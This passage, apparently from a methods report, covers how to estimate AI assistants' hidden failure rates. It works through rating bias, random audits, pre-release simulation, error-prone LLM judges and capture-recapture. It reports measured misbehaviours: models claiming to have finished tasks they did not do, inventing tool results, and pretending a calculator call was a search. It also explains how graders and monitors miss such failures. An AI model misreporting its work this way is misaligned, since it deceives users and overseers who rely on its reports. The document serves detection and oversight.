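The informed model's error was 4 to 13 points throughout. The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results range from 2.5 to 43. When users were no more likely to rate bad answers than good ones, the informed model did worse than the plain average because it corrected for a bias that did not exist.

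At the 10-to-1 setting, four models without this information gave estimates that were off by 22 to 33 points. One assumed that users rate good and bad answers equally often within a topic, and its estimate was 26 points too low. Another allowed the two rates to differ but kept each rate the same across topics, and its estimate was 22 points too high.

How well a model fits the ratings does not show which estimate to trust, because a model can predict who will click and how they will vote while being badly wrong about everyone else. The informed model and the one whose estimate was 26 points too low predicted ratings almost equally well in topics held out of the calculation.

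The informed model also had advantages that a developer would lack. Its prior for the rating rate of good answers was centered on 7%, exactly the average of the range from which the simulation drew that rate. Users rated 16.7% of the answers at the 10-to-1 setting, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers cite for commercial systems. Even so, the model's 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. When the researchers repeated the simulation 50 times, the interval contained the true value every time, but it was typically 40 points wide. Guessing 50% without any ratings would have missed by 12.5 points.

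Developers also cannot read the two rates directly from their records, which show thumbs-up as a share of all answers, not of good ones. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest starting from the assumption that about half the answers are good, which makes κ equal to thumbs-down divided by thumbs-up. Substituting that value into the relation above gives equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users, whatever the ratings are. The model can move away from this starting point, but a developer needs outside evidence, such as correct labels from a random audit, to know whether it has moved far enough.

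### Using transcripts to narrow the bounds

Unrated conversations still have transcripts, so Chen and colleagues have an LLM assess every conversation, for example by judging whether it solved the customer's problem. The rated conversations show which assessments usually go with each rating. The researchers use this to calculate which mixtures of missing ratings could have produced the assessments of the unrated conversations.

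Among customers who would give the same rating in the same circumstances, the LLM's assessment must be unrelated to whether they leave a rating. It does not have to predict the rating accurately. The assumption would fail if, for example, talkative customers received lower assessments and also left ratings more often than equally dissatisfied quiet customers. Ordinary data cannot test this assumption, which depends on ratings that nobody left.

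In a test on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, the method narrowed the range of possible average ratings by 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. Human annotators had rated every conversation, and LLMs simulating customers determined which ratings were hidden. The original 2.05-point range implies that about half the ratings remained visible, a far larger share than a typical assistant receives.

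### Satisfied users and correct answers

All these methods estimate how users would rate the answers if everyone left a rating, not how many answers were correct. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

Hong and Potteiger read 83 conversations in which the customer's rating and GPT-4.1's estimate differed by at least two points. In 29 of them, the customer's rating was higher than the estimate even though the conversation had not solved the problem. One customer's order was missing a large bag of product. The assistant could only record the details, but the customer rated the interaction 5 out of 5.

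Complaints can also make users seem less satisfied than they are. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* found that negative survey comments were a poor indicator of low overall satisfaction. People who like a product may still report a specific problem because they want it fixed.

The simulation by Morandi and Viswanathan leaves out this difference between satisfaction and correctness. Its users gave a thumbs-up to every good answer they rated and a thumbs-down to every bad one, so no failure fooled them. Real ratings can overstate dissatisfaction while also missing hidden failures, and the two errors partly cancel. Suppose the 100,000 answers in the first example divide like this:

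| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfied | 50,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| User dissatisfied | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 55,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 |

Half the ratings are positive, 80% of users are satisfied and 55% of answers are correct. A perfect correction for who leaves ratings would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%, which is right for satisfaction but 25 points too high for correctness. The uncorrected estimate was only five points too low for correctness.

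If satisfied users are equally likely to click whether or not their answer is correct, about 375 of the 1,000 thumbs-up are for wrong answers. Weighting each of these by 80 gives the 30,000 satisfied users who got wrong answers. But a thumbs-up for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a correct answer, so someone has to check the answers to find the errors.

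## Auditing a random sample of use

An auditor who checks a random sample of answers does not depend on users to notice failures. An answer that pleased the user is as likely to be sampled as one that annoyed them. The auditor also knows each answer's chance of selection, which developers have to guess when they adjust user ratings for selection bias. But audits are expensive because someone who can recognize the failure has to examine every sampled answer.

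### What to sample and what the checker needs

The auditor has to choose a unit to sample, such as conversations or answers, and the choice affects the result. Suppose 900 conversations contain two answers each and another 100 contain 50 each. The long conversations would make up about 10% of a random sample of conversations but supply about 74% of a random sample of answers.

The auditor then needs a complete list of those units to sample from. The *SWE-chat* records, for example, may be incomplete because they can leave out sessions in which the developer threw away all the code. The list should also cover several weeks, because Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

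What the checker needs depends on the failure. The times in this table are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Failure | Unit | What the checker needs | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | One reference | Catalogs of published work | 5 |
| Real source that does not support the claim | One claim and its source | The full text of the source | 20 |
| False report of finished work | One closing report | The files and the complete tool log | 45 |
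| Subtly wrong code | One code change | The project, a way to run it and the user's requirements | 90 |

Checkers should judge the work before they see how the user reacted, because a satisfied user can make a wrong answer look right. They also need a way to mark cases as undecided. If they confirm 95 failures in 9,500 cases and leave another 190 undecided, the failure rate in the sample could be from 1% to 3%.

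### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor checks n cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate of about 3/n. After 300 clean cases, the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

Measuring a rate takes many more cases than showing that it is low. For a margin of error d at 95% confidence, the number is:

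n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

With a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, this comes to about 9,500 cases.

| True failure rate | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | Cases to measure the rate to within a fifth of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 860 |
| 1% | 300 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 960,000 |

The required sample size is almost the same whether the assistant has a million conversations a month or a billion. It depends heavily on how common the failure is, which is why Yang and colleagues needed only 435 reports to measure a rate of 37% to within about five points.

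At the invented times above, checking 9,500 references would take about 790 hours. Checking 9,500 code changes would take 14,250 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If 950 users supplied ten cases each, and cases from the same user were slightly correlated (0.05), the 9,500 cases would give only as much precision as about 6,550 independent ones.

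The 3/n rule assumes that the checker would recognize even a single failure. If the checker recognized only half of all failures, the limit would double. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehavior, they more cautiously assumed that their automated search would find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. They could therefore rely on finding only kinds that occurred at least about 2.9 times per 100,000 answers, or 20 times in the sample. The 3/n rule would have given a limit of 0.4 per 100,000.

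### Checking risky work more often

An auditor can reduce the amount of checking needed by dividing the work into groups, called strata, and checking more cases from the groups where failures are likely. The auditor then weights each group's results by its share of all use, as in reweighting ratings by topic.

In this invented example, long agent tasks make up a tenth of use but contain most of the failures.

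| Group | Share of use | True failure rate | Cases checked | Failures expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long agent tasks | 10% | 9.1% | 1,600 | about 146 |
| Everything else | 90% | 0.1% | 1,600 | about 2 |

About 4.6% of the checked cases contain a failure, which overstates the overall rate because half the sample comes from the risky tenth. Weighting each group by its share of use gives 0.1 × 9.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1%. With 3,200 cases, the margin of error is about 0.2 points, which would take 9,500 cases without the grouping.

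The saving in hours is smaller because risky cases tend to take longer to check. If an agent task takes an hour to check and any other case takes 15 minutes, the grouped audit takes 2,000 hours and the ordinary one about 3,090. Checking somewhat fewer agent tasks (1,190) and more of everything else (2,350) would give the same precision in about 1,770 hours.

The method works badly if the auditor is wrong about where the failures are. If both groups failed at a rate of 1%, the 3,200 cases would give a margin of error of 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for a simple random sample of the same size. Each failure found in the larger group also moves the estimate nine times as much as one found among the agent tasks, so finding one or two more or fewer by chance can noticeably change the estimate.

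A developer might also group conversations by whether they drew a complaint, then check all of those that did and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be large, because the hidden failures are in the conversations without complaints.

### Forecasting failures before release

An ordinary audit has to wait until people have used a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate a new model's failure rates from conversations with an older one:

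1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Discard the older model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply.
3. Use an automated search to look for new kinds of misbehavior in the replies, and add any to the list of known kinds.
4. Have a grader model label each reply for every kind on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
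5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues tested this on 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. They finalized their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results from real use. The table shows the number of cases per 100,000 assistant turns for six kinds that users could easily miss.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
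|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have completed a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
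| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The forecast for tool results predicted a threefold rise, and the rate in real use did roughly triple. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall when the rate rose.

Across three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that occurs ten times per 100,000 turns, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. But many rates change little from one model to the next, so a developer could also do fairly well by assuming no change. On the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, the simulation did not beat that assumption for GPT-5.4. It did better on the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer estimate for eight of them.

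To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 re-answer messages from its own real conversations. The rates should have matched those from real use, but for some behaviors they differed greatly. The largest errors therefore came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

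An accurate forecast does not show that the failure rate is right. The same graders supplied both the predicted and observed rates, so if they missed half the false claims before release and half afterward, the forecast would still look accurate. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Long agent tasks are harder to simulate because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return. An unreleased model can't safely edit live files or send real requests, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then asked a third model to tell real continuations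 from simulated ones, shown in pairs. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra material, this happened only 11.6% of the time.

A simulated tool can return a realistic response that is wrong. If it returns "deployment successful", nobody learns whether the real service would have started. The original session is also a weaker guide when the new agent takes a very different route. And the simulation stops before the user's next message, so it can't show whether a developer would have caught a false report or whether later sessions would have built on it. OpenAI says that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments, but it was estimating rates of misbehavior, not the eventual effects of a mistake.

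Outside auditors can use public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues started from 100,000 WildChat conversations, their predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The error for any one behavior can be much larger. OpenAI reports in a companion post that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate.

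### Conversations that auditors cannot read

Developers can limit how much private information an audit exposes. In OpenAI's study, software removed account identifiers and identifying details before the analysis, models did the grading, and the company published only overall rates and comparisons. These precautions also make errors harder to find. Outsiders cannot recheck the labels, and if software removed the names from a legal question, a checker might be unable to tell whether a cited case exists.

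A random sample leaves out users who opt out, and the ChatGPT analysis also excluded business accounts, Codex sessions and conversations with attached files. Many of the failures that are hardest to see, such as a false claim to have read every file, occur in the kinds of work it excluded.

As with missing ratings, a larger sample does not make up for the conversations that auditors cannot read. Suppose auditors can read 60% of conversations and find failures in 1% of them. The overall rate is 1% if the other 40% have the same rate, but 2.6% if 5% of them contain failures. Manski's bounds put the overall rate anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%. The margin of 0.2 points from checking 9,500 cases applies only to the conversations that auditors can read.

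The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a random sample of people about crimes against them, has a similar problem. About 49% of the people selected answered in 2024, down from nearly 90% in 1993 (Lohr, 2025, *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*). The survey's published margins of error do not account for the possibility that people who decline have experienced more or less crime than those who answer.

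Business customers could reduce the gap by auditing their own records and sharing only the totals. Developers can also study how their own staff use a product, as OpenAI did with Codex, but employees of an AI company probably use it differently from employees of an accounting firm.

### How medicine and crime statistics measured their reporting gaps

Other fields have long compared voluntary reports with a separate count of the same events. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries that had used intensive data collection to find side effects of medicines. Across these studies, a median of 94% of side effects had never reached the official reporting system.

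Reporting rates varied too much between studies for a single multiplier to suit every count of reports. Only 6% of reactions were reported, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 17, but in the middle half of the studies the unreported share ran from 82% to 98%, which corresponds to multipliers from about 6 to 50. More serious reactions also went mostly unreported, with a median unreported share of 95% in five of the hospital studies.

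The gap also differs by type of reaction. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders and spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction. The ratio of reports to admissions ranged from 0% to 130%. Where the ratio exceeded 100%, the hospital data contained fewer cases than the reports, so the supposedly fuller hospital count was incomplete or based on a different classification of cases.

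Hospitals can also search their own records for harm. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) searched the records of 795 randomly selected patients at three US hospitals. Trained reviewers looked through each chart for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result or an antidote. When they found one, they investigated whether medical care had harmed the patient, and a physician reviewed their conclusion.

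This review found 354 of the 393 harmful events the study identified. An automated search of billing and discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four, or about 1%. All three hospitals had well-established safety programs. The true total is probably higher than 393, because charts don't record everything that happens to a patient.

A newer study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found a smaller gap. It checked whether hospitals had recorded harm to Medicare patients that investigators had already identified. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 events were missing from the hospitals' records of harm, and the investigators couldn't tell for another 16%. According to TechTarget,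 the missing share in a 2012 report was 86%. These figures cover every system a hospital used to track harm, so they are not directly comparable with the 1% for voluntary reports.

In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. HHS OIG found that hospitals often defined harm narrowly. An AI developer would have the same problem if its auditors counted a skipped file as a failure but its support staff did not.

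Crime surveys measure how much crime goes unreported by asking victims. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that police learned of 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes in the US survey. The share was 75% for vehicle theft but 25% for most other household theft. Some victims did not report because they feared reprisal, believed the police could not help, or thought the crime was too trivial.

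The results also depend on how the questions are asked. In 2024, half the survey's sample received a redesigned questionnaire. The rate of violent crime was 23.3 per 1,000 people with the old version and 28.7 with the new one, according to Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. The robbery rate was 2.2 with both, while the rate of rape and sexual assault was 2.0 with the old and 3.2 with the new. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the difference was generally larger for crimes that victims report less often. Vehicle theft is an exception, because victims usually report it but its rate was still higher with the new version, at 8.9 per 1,000 households compared with 6.3.

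Fraud is a closer parallel to an assistant's false claim because it works by misleading the victim. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* cites an estimate that one in seven frauds reached the police or the national reporting service. This estimate also comes from a survey of victims, so it leaves out anyone who never realized they had been cheated.

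A survey of AI users would also miss failures that users didn't notice, though it could estimate how many noticed failures go unreported, and perhaps why. Chart review is a better model for finding unnoticed failures, because it doesn't depend on the patient knowing that anything went wrong. An auditor of coding agents could look for triggers such as a failed test followed by a report of success, or a claim to have read a file that never appears in the tool log. Like a chart reviewer, the auditor would miss failures that leave no trigger, so some sessions without triggers would also need a full check.

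A conversation log often gives a checker less evidence than a hospital chart, which continues after the treatment and may record the harm. The log usually ends before anyone relies on the answer, so the checker has to run the code or look up the source to find out whether the answer was right.

The hospital percentages don't carry over to AI. Hospital reports come from trained staff, while an assistant's user may know little about the subject of the answer. Assistants also change every few months. If a new model made the same mistakes less visibly, a developer who applied the previous model's capture rate could badly underestimate the number of failures.

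## Allowing for judges that make mistakes

An LLM judge costs much less per case than an expert, so a developer can have it read a far larger sample. But the judge misses some failures and flags some good answers, and when failures are rare, its false flags can easily outnumber its true ones.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it doesn't flag. Suppose 1% of 100,000 answers contain a failure, and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

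| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| No failure | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,770 | 96,230 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 3.77% of the answers, nearly four times the true rate, and 79% of its flags are false. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because 75% of the flags would still be false.

A developer who knows both error rates can work backward from the flagged rate:

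True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0077 ÷ 0.77, or 1%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave it for medical tests, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. The correction adjusts the overall rate but does not show which flags are false.

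The correction matters most at low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar criticisms, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those values, the correction leaves a flagged rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a flagged rate of 5% to about 2%.

Low rates also make the result very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the judge in the example had a specificity of 98%, the same 3.77% would mean a true rate of 2.3%. At 96%, the formula gives a negative number. An error of ten points in the sensitivity would only move the estimate to about 0.9% or 1.1%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when it measured how often models recommended items missing from a catalog. For one catalog, the specificity was estimated from three labels,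 and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### A citation audit in which every flag was false

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an automated audit that İlter published in January. The first version covered 50 recent survey papers on large language models and reported that 17.0% of their citations were "phantoms" that led to no existing work. İlter argued that this was a lower bound. After a reader asked how the figure fitted the paper's own breakdown, İlter repeated the audit and found a rate of about 0.14%.

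The original software read the citations from the text of PDF files, which had often lost its spaces. When a DOI ran into the next words, the software took the whole string as the identifier. The resulting link didn't work, so the software labeled the citation a hallucination. Of the 154 citations with supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had incomplete identifiers. Missing spaces also kept real titles from matching their database entries. Some "citations" were apparently fragments of tables and captions.

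İlter traced all 939 phantoms back to the papers:

| What the phantom was | Number |
|---|---|
| A real work that the new audit verified automatically | 652 |
| A real work with a wrong identifier, a nonscholarly source or a reference the new audit could not fully match or check | 42 |
| A reference that İlter reviewed by hand and did not judge fabricated | 37 |
| Text that matched no reference in the paper | 208 |
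| A fabricated reference | 0 |

The first audit also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers contained a third of the references and nine of the 13 fabricated ones.

For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files. Software looked up each one in the DOI system and three databases, recording "not found" separately from "could not check". It verified 8,645 of 9,281 references. İlter then reviewed 326 doubtful ones with help from Claude and judged 13 to be fabricated, which is 0.14% of the 9,012 references that were scholarly and checkable (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

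Better extraction alone would not have been enough. The new software's first pass marked 49 references (0.54%) as possible fabrications, but only five of them were fabricated, and it missed eight others. Most of the 13 fabricated references mix real and invented details. One cites a real paper called "Self-Refine" with its correct identifier, so checking only the identifier would not reveal that the reference invents the authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title.

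The new figure could be somewhat low, because the first pass compared titles but not authors, and no second person checked the verdicts. These limitations are unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold difference. Checking a few dozen of the original phantoms by hand would have exposed the problem.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a large sample that a judge has labeled with a small one that experts have labeled too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

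Estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) × Σ [f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ]

The first part of the formula is the share of the N machine-labeled answers that the judge flags. The second part uses the n answers that experts also checked. For each of these, f is 1 if the judge flags the answer, and Y is 1 if the experts find a failure, so the second part measures how much the judge overstates the failure rate. The formula subtracts this amount from the first part.

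For example, suppose the judge flags 3.77% of a million answers. Experts and the judge both check another 10,000 answers. The judge flags 380 (3.80%), but the experts find only 98 failures (0.98%). The judge overstates the failure rate in this sample by 2.82 percentage points, so the estimate for the million answers is 3.77% − 2.82% = 0.95%.

The margin of error is about 0.35 points, compared with 0.2 for the experts' sample alone. Adding a million machine labels makes the estimate less precise, because the judge's many false flags add noise. A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the judge's labels less weight, about a fifth in this example. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that tuning reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the experts', which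 is only 0.16 here.

The table shows how many answers experts would have to check to measure a 1% failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points, assuming unlimited machine labels and a judge with 80% sensitivity. The figures for the three corrections follow from variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Judge's specificity 97% | Judge's specificity 99.9% |
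|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 49,000 | 3,900 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30,000 | 2,900 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 8,000 | 2,800 |
| Experts sample flagged and unflagged answers separately | 3,400 | 2,100 |

With the weaker judge, a developer does best to use the flags only to decide which answers experts should check. The experts would look at about 880 flagged answers and 2,490 unflagged ones. As in the grouped audit of agent tasks, the estimate would depend heavily on about five failures in the unflagged group.

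Comparisons on real models also suggest that judges often save little expert work. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even under idealized conditions, correcting the judge's verdicts took fewer human labels than checking the answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but correcting those verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge could be right most of the time by accepting nearly every answer.

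### When the expert sample is out of date

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the expert-labeled answers come from the same mix of use as the rest, that the experts are right, and that nobody tuned the judge on the experts' sample. Rogan–Gladen allows the failure rate to change, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this Rogan–Gladen's main advantage in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose experts labeled a sample when the failure rate was 1%, the rate has since doubled, and the judge now flags 4.54% of answers. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 2%, while prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 1.77%.

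A new model can break Rogan–Gladen's assumption too. If its failures are subtler, the judge's sensitivity might drop from 80% to 40%. The true failure rate could then rise from 1% to 1.5%, while a developer who reused the judge's old error rates would estimate that it had fallen to 0.7%.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind when comparing two models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model and 1.09 for the other, where a total of 1 is no better than chance. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before applying the same correction to both.

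No correction helps if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. An automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human review found 23 distinct defects. When the flagged rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can only be zero or negative.

The system's LLM judge had detected many such problems, and it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or the shopping cart under brand voice. The gate did not use those scores and reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Fixing this would have required new categories and a connection between the judge and the gate, but not necessarily a better model.

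### Failures that experts also miss

Every correction assumes the experts' labels are correct. If 2% of answers contain a failure and the experts recognize only half of them, all the methods in the table will converge on 1%. A better judge would not raise the estimate, because the correction would treat any failures that the experts had missed as false alarms and subtract them.

Careful reviewers do miss defects. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, two people independently read 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one reader had missed a defect.

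Experts can also repeat the judge's mistakes. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which may have biased labelers toward agreeing with it. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who build a reference set share the judges' biases, the correction will be wrong with no sign of the error. The same limit applies to FaithDetector, whose scores measure agreement with its researchers' labels.

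### Blind spots that models share

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this led judges to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider.

Adding a second judge helps less than one might expect. If two judges miss shares m₁ and m₂ of failures, and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

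Share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two judges each miss 30% of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss the same case 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, this rises to about 17%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this relation to study pairs of models that judged the same true and false claims. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With the first, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share also depended on each model's own accuracy, and a judge from another family may be less accurate.

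Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one with independent errors. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the 51 may be matters of interpretation.

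Having experts label a random sample of conversations can still correct the total for failures that both the assistant and the judge miss, as long as the experts recognize them. It doesn't show which of the conversations read only by the judge contain these failures, and a rare type of failure may not appear in the sample. If the experts use a similar model to check the answers, they may also miss the failures that model misses.

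### What users find and what judges find

Users can supply information that no model has. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that user feedback helped models address real complaints that they often could not address alone, and that an LLM judge often failed to prefer the repaired answer. In a more controlled test, they took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model make four faulty versions of each, one for each of four kinds of error. One kind left out an essential detail, such as the condition that limits a database deletion command to inactive users, without which it would delete every user. The same model and a weaker one then tried to repair the answers, with and without simulated feedback.

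When the judge compared an answer containing a planted error with the original, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse when comparing two attempted repairs. In 205 cases, the stronger model had fixed the error only when it had feedback. The judge preferred the fixed answer in 55% of these cases and otherwise chose the faulty one or called a tie. For a weaker model's repairs, it chose correctly 81% of the time.

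Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that models are bad at judging the cases they are bad at repairing. To test this, they had the stronger model judge the weaker one's repairs. The stronger model chose correctly in 88% of cases where it could fix the error without help, but in 72% of cases where it needed feedback.

The controlled test is better evidence than the real complaints, because human checks of whether a repair had worked agreed well with the automatic labels in the test (Cohen's kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the complaints (0.24). The judge in the test had to choose the better answer overall without being told which error to look for, so the test does not show that judges are unable to detect such errors. The real complaints came only from users who had noticed a problem, so they cannot be used to estimate how many problems users miss.

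Judges have an advantage over users when the evidence is somewhere users seldom look. For example, OpenAI's graders found calculator hacking in the logs, though the answers gave users little reason to suspect it. But a judge needs to see that evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that told a user its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in any of three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it pointed to the passage that gave the price.

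Kumar and colleagues tested judges on a collection of labeled claims and scored them by the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. Access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Potts and Sudhof's judge labeled failures from tags without reading the conversations, so it could find only what the taggers had recorded.

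| Failure | Who is better placed to find it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The answer misunderstands the request | The user | Only the user knows what they meant |
| The result causes visible damage, such as deleted data | The user | The damage may appear outside the conversation |
| A completion claim contradicts the tool log | A judge with the log | Few users read the whole log |
| A real source does not support the claim | A judge with the source text | Few users open the source |
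| The assistant contradicts an earlier message or loses track of an order | A judge that reads the whole conversation, or an attentive user | One reply may look correct by itself |
| Code breaks an unwritten business rule | A user or colleague who knows the rule | The rule is not in the judge's material |
| A specialized error is beyond the judge's ability | An expert | The judge may make the same error, and a layperson may not recognize it |

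## Estimates from overlap, repeats and planted errors

Users and LLM judges find partly different failures. If both examine the same conversations, a developer can compare what they found to estimate how many failures both missed.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If a tenth of the new batch carries marks, they infer that they had marked about a tenth of the population.

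With failures, a place on one detector's list serves as the mark. Suppose users report 40 failures, a judge finds 60, and 24 are on both lists. The judge found 24 of the 40 failures that users reported, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all failures, there must be 100 in total. The general formula is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of failures each detector found, and m is the number both found. Users and the judge together found 76 different failures, so about 24 went undetected.

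This estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it has no value when the overlap is zero. Chapman's version removes most of the problem:

Estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

In the example it gives 99, with a 95% interval of about 81 to 118.

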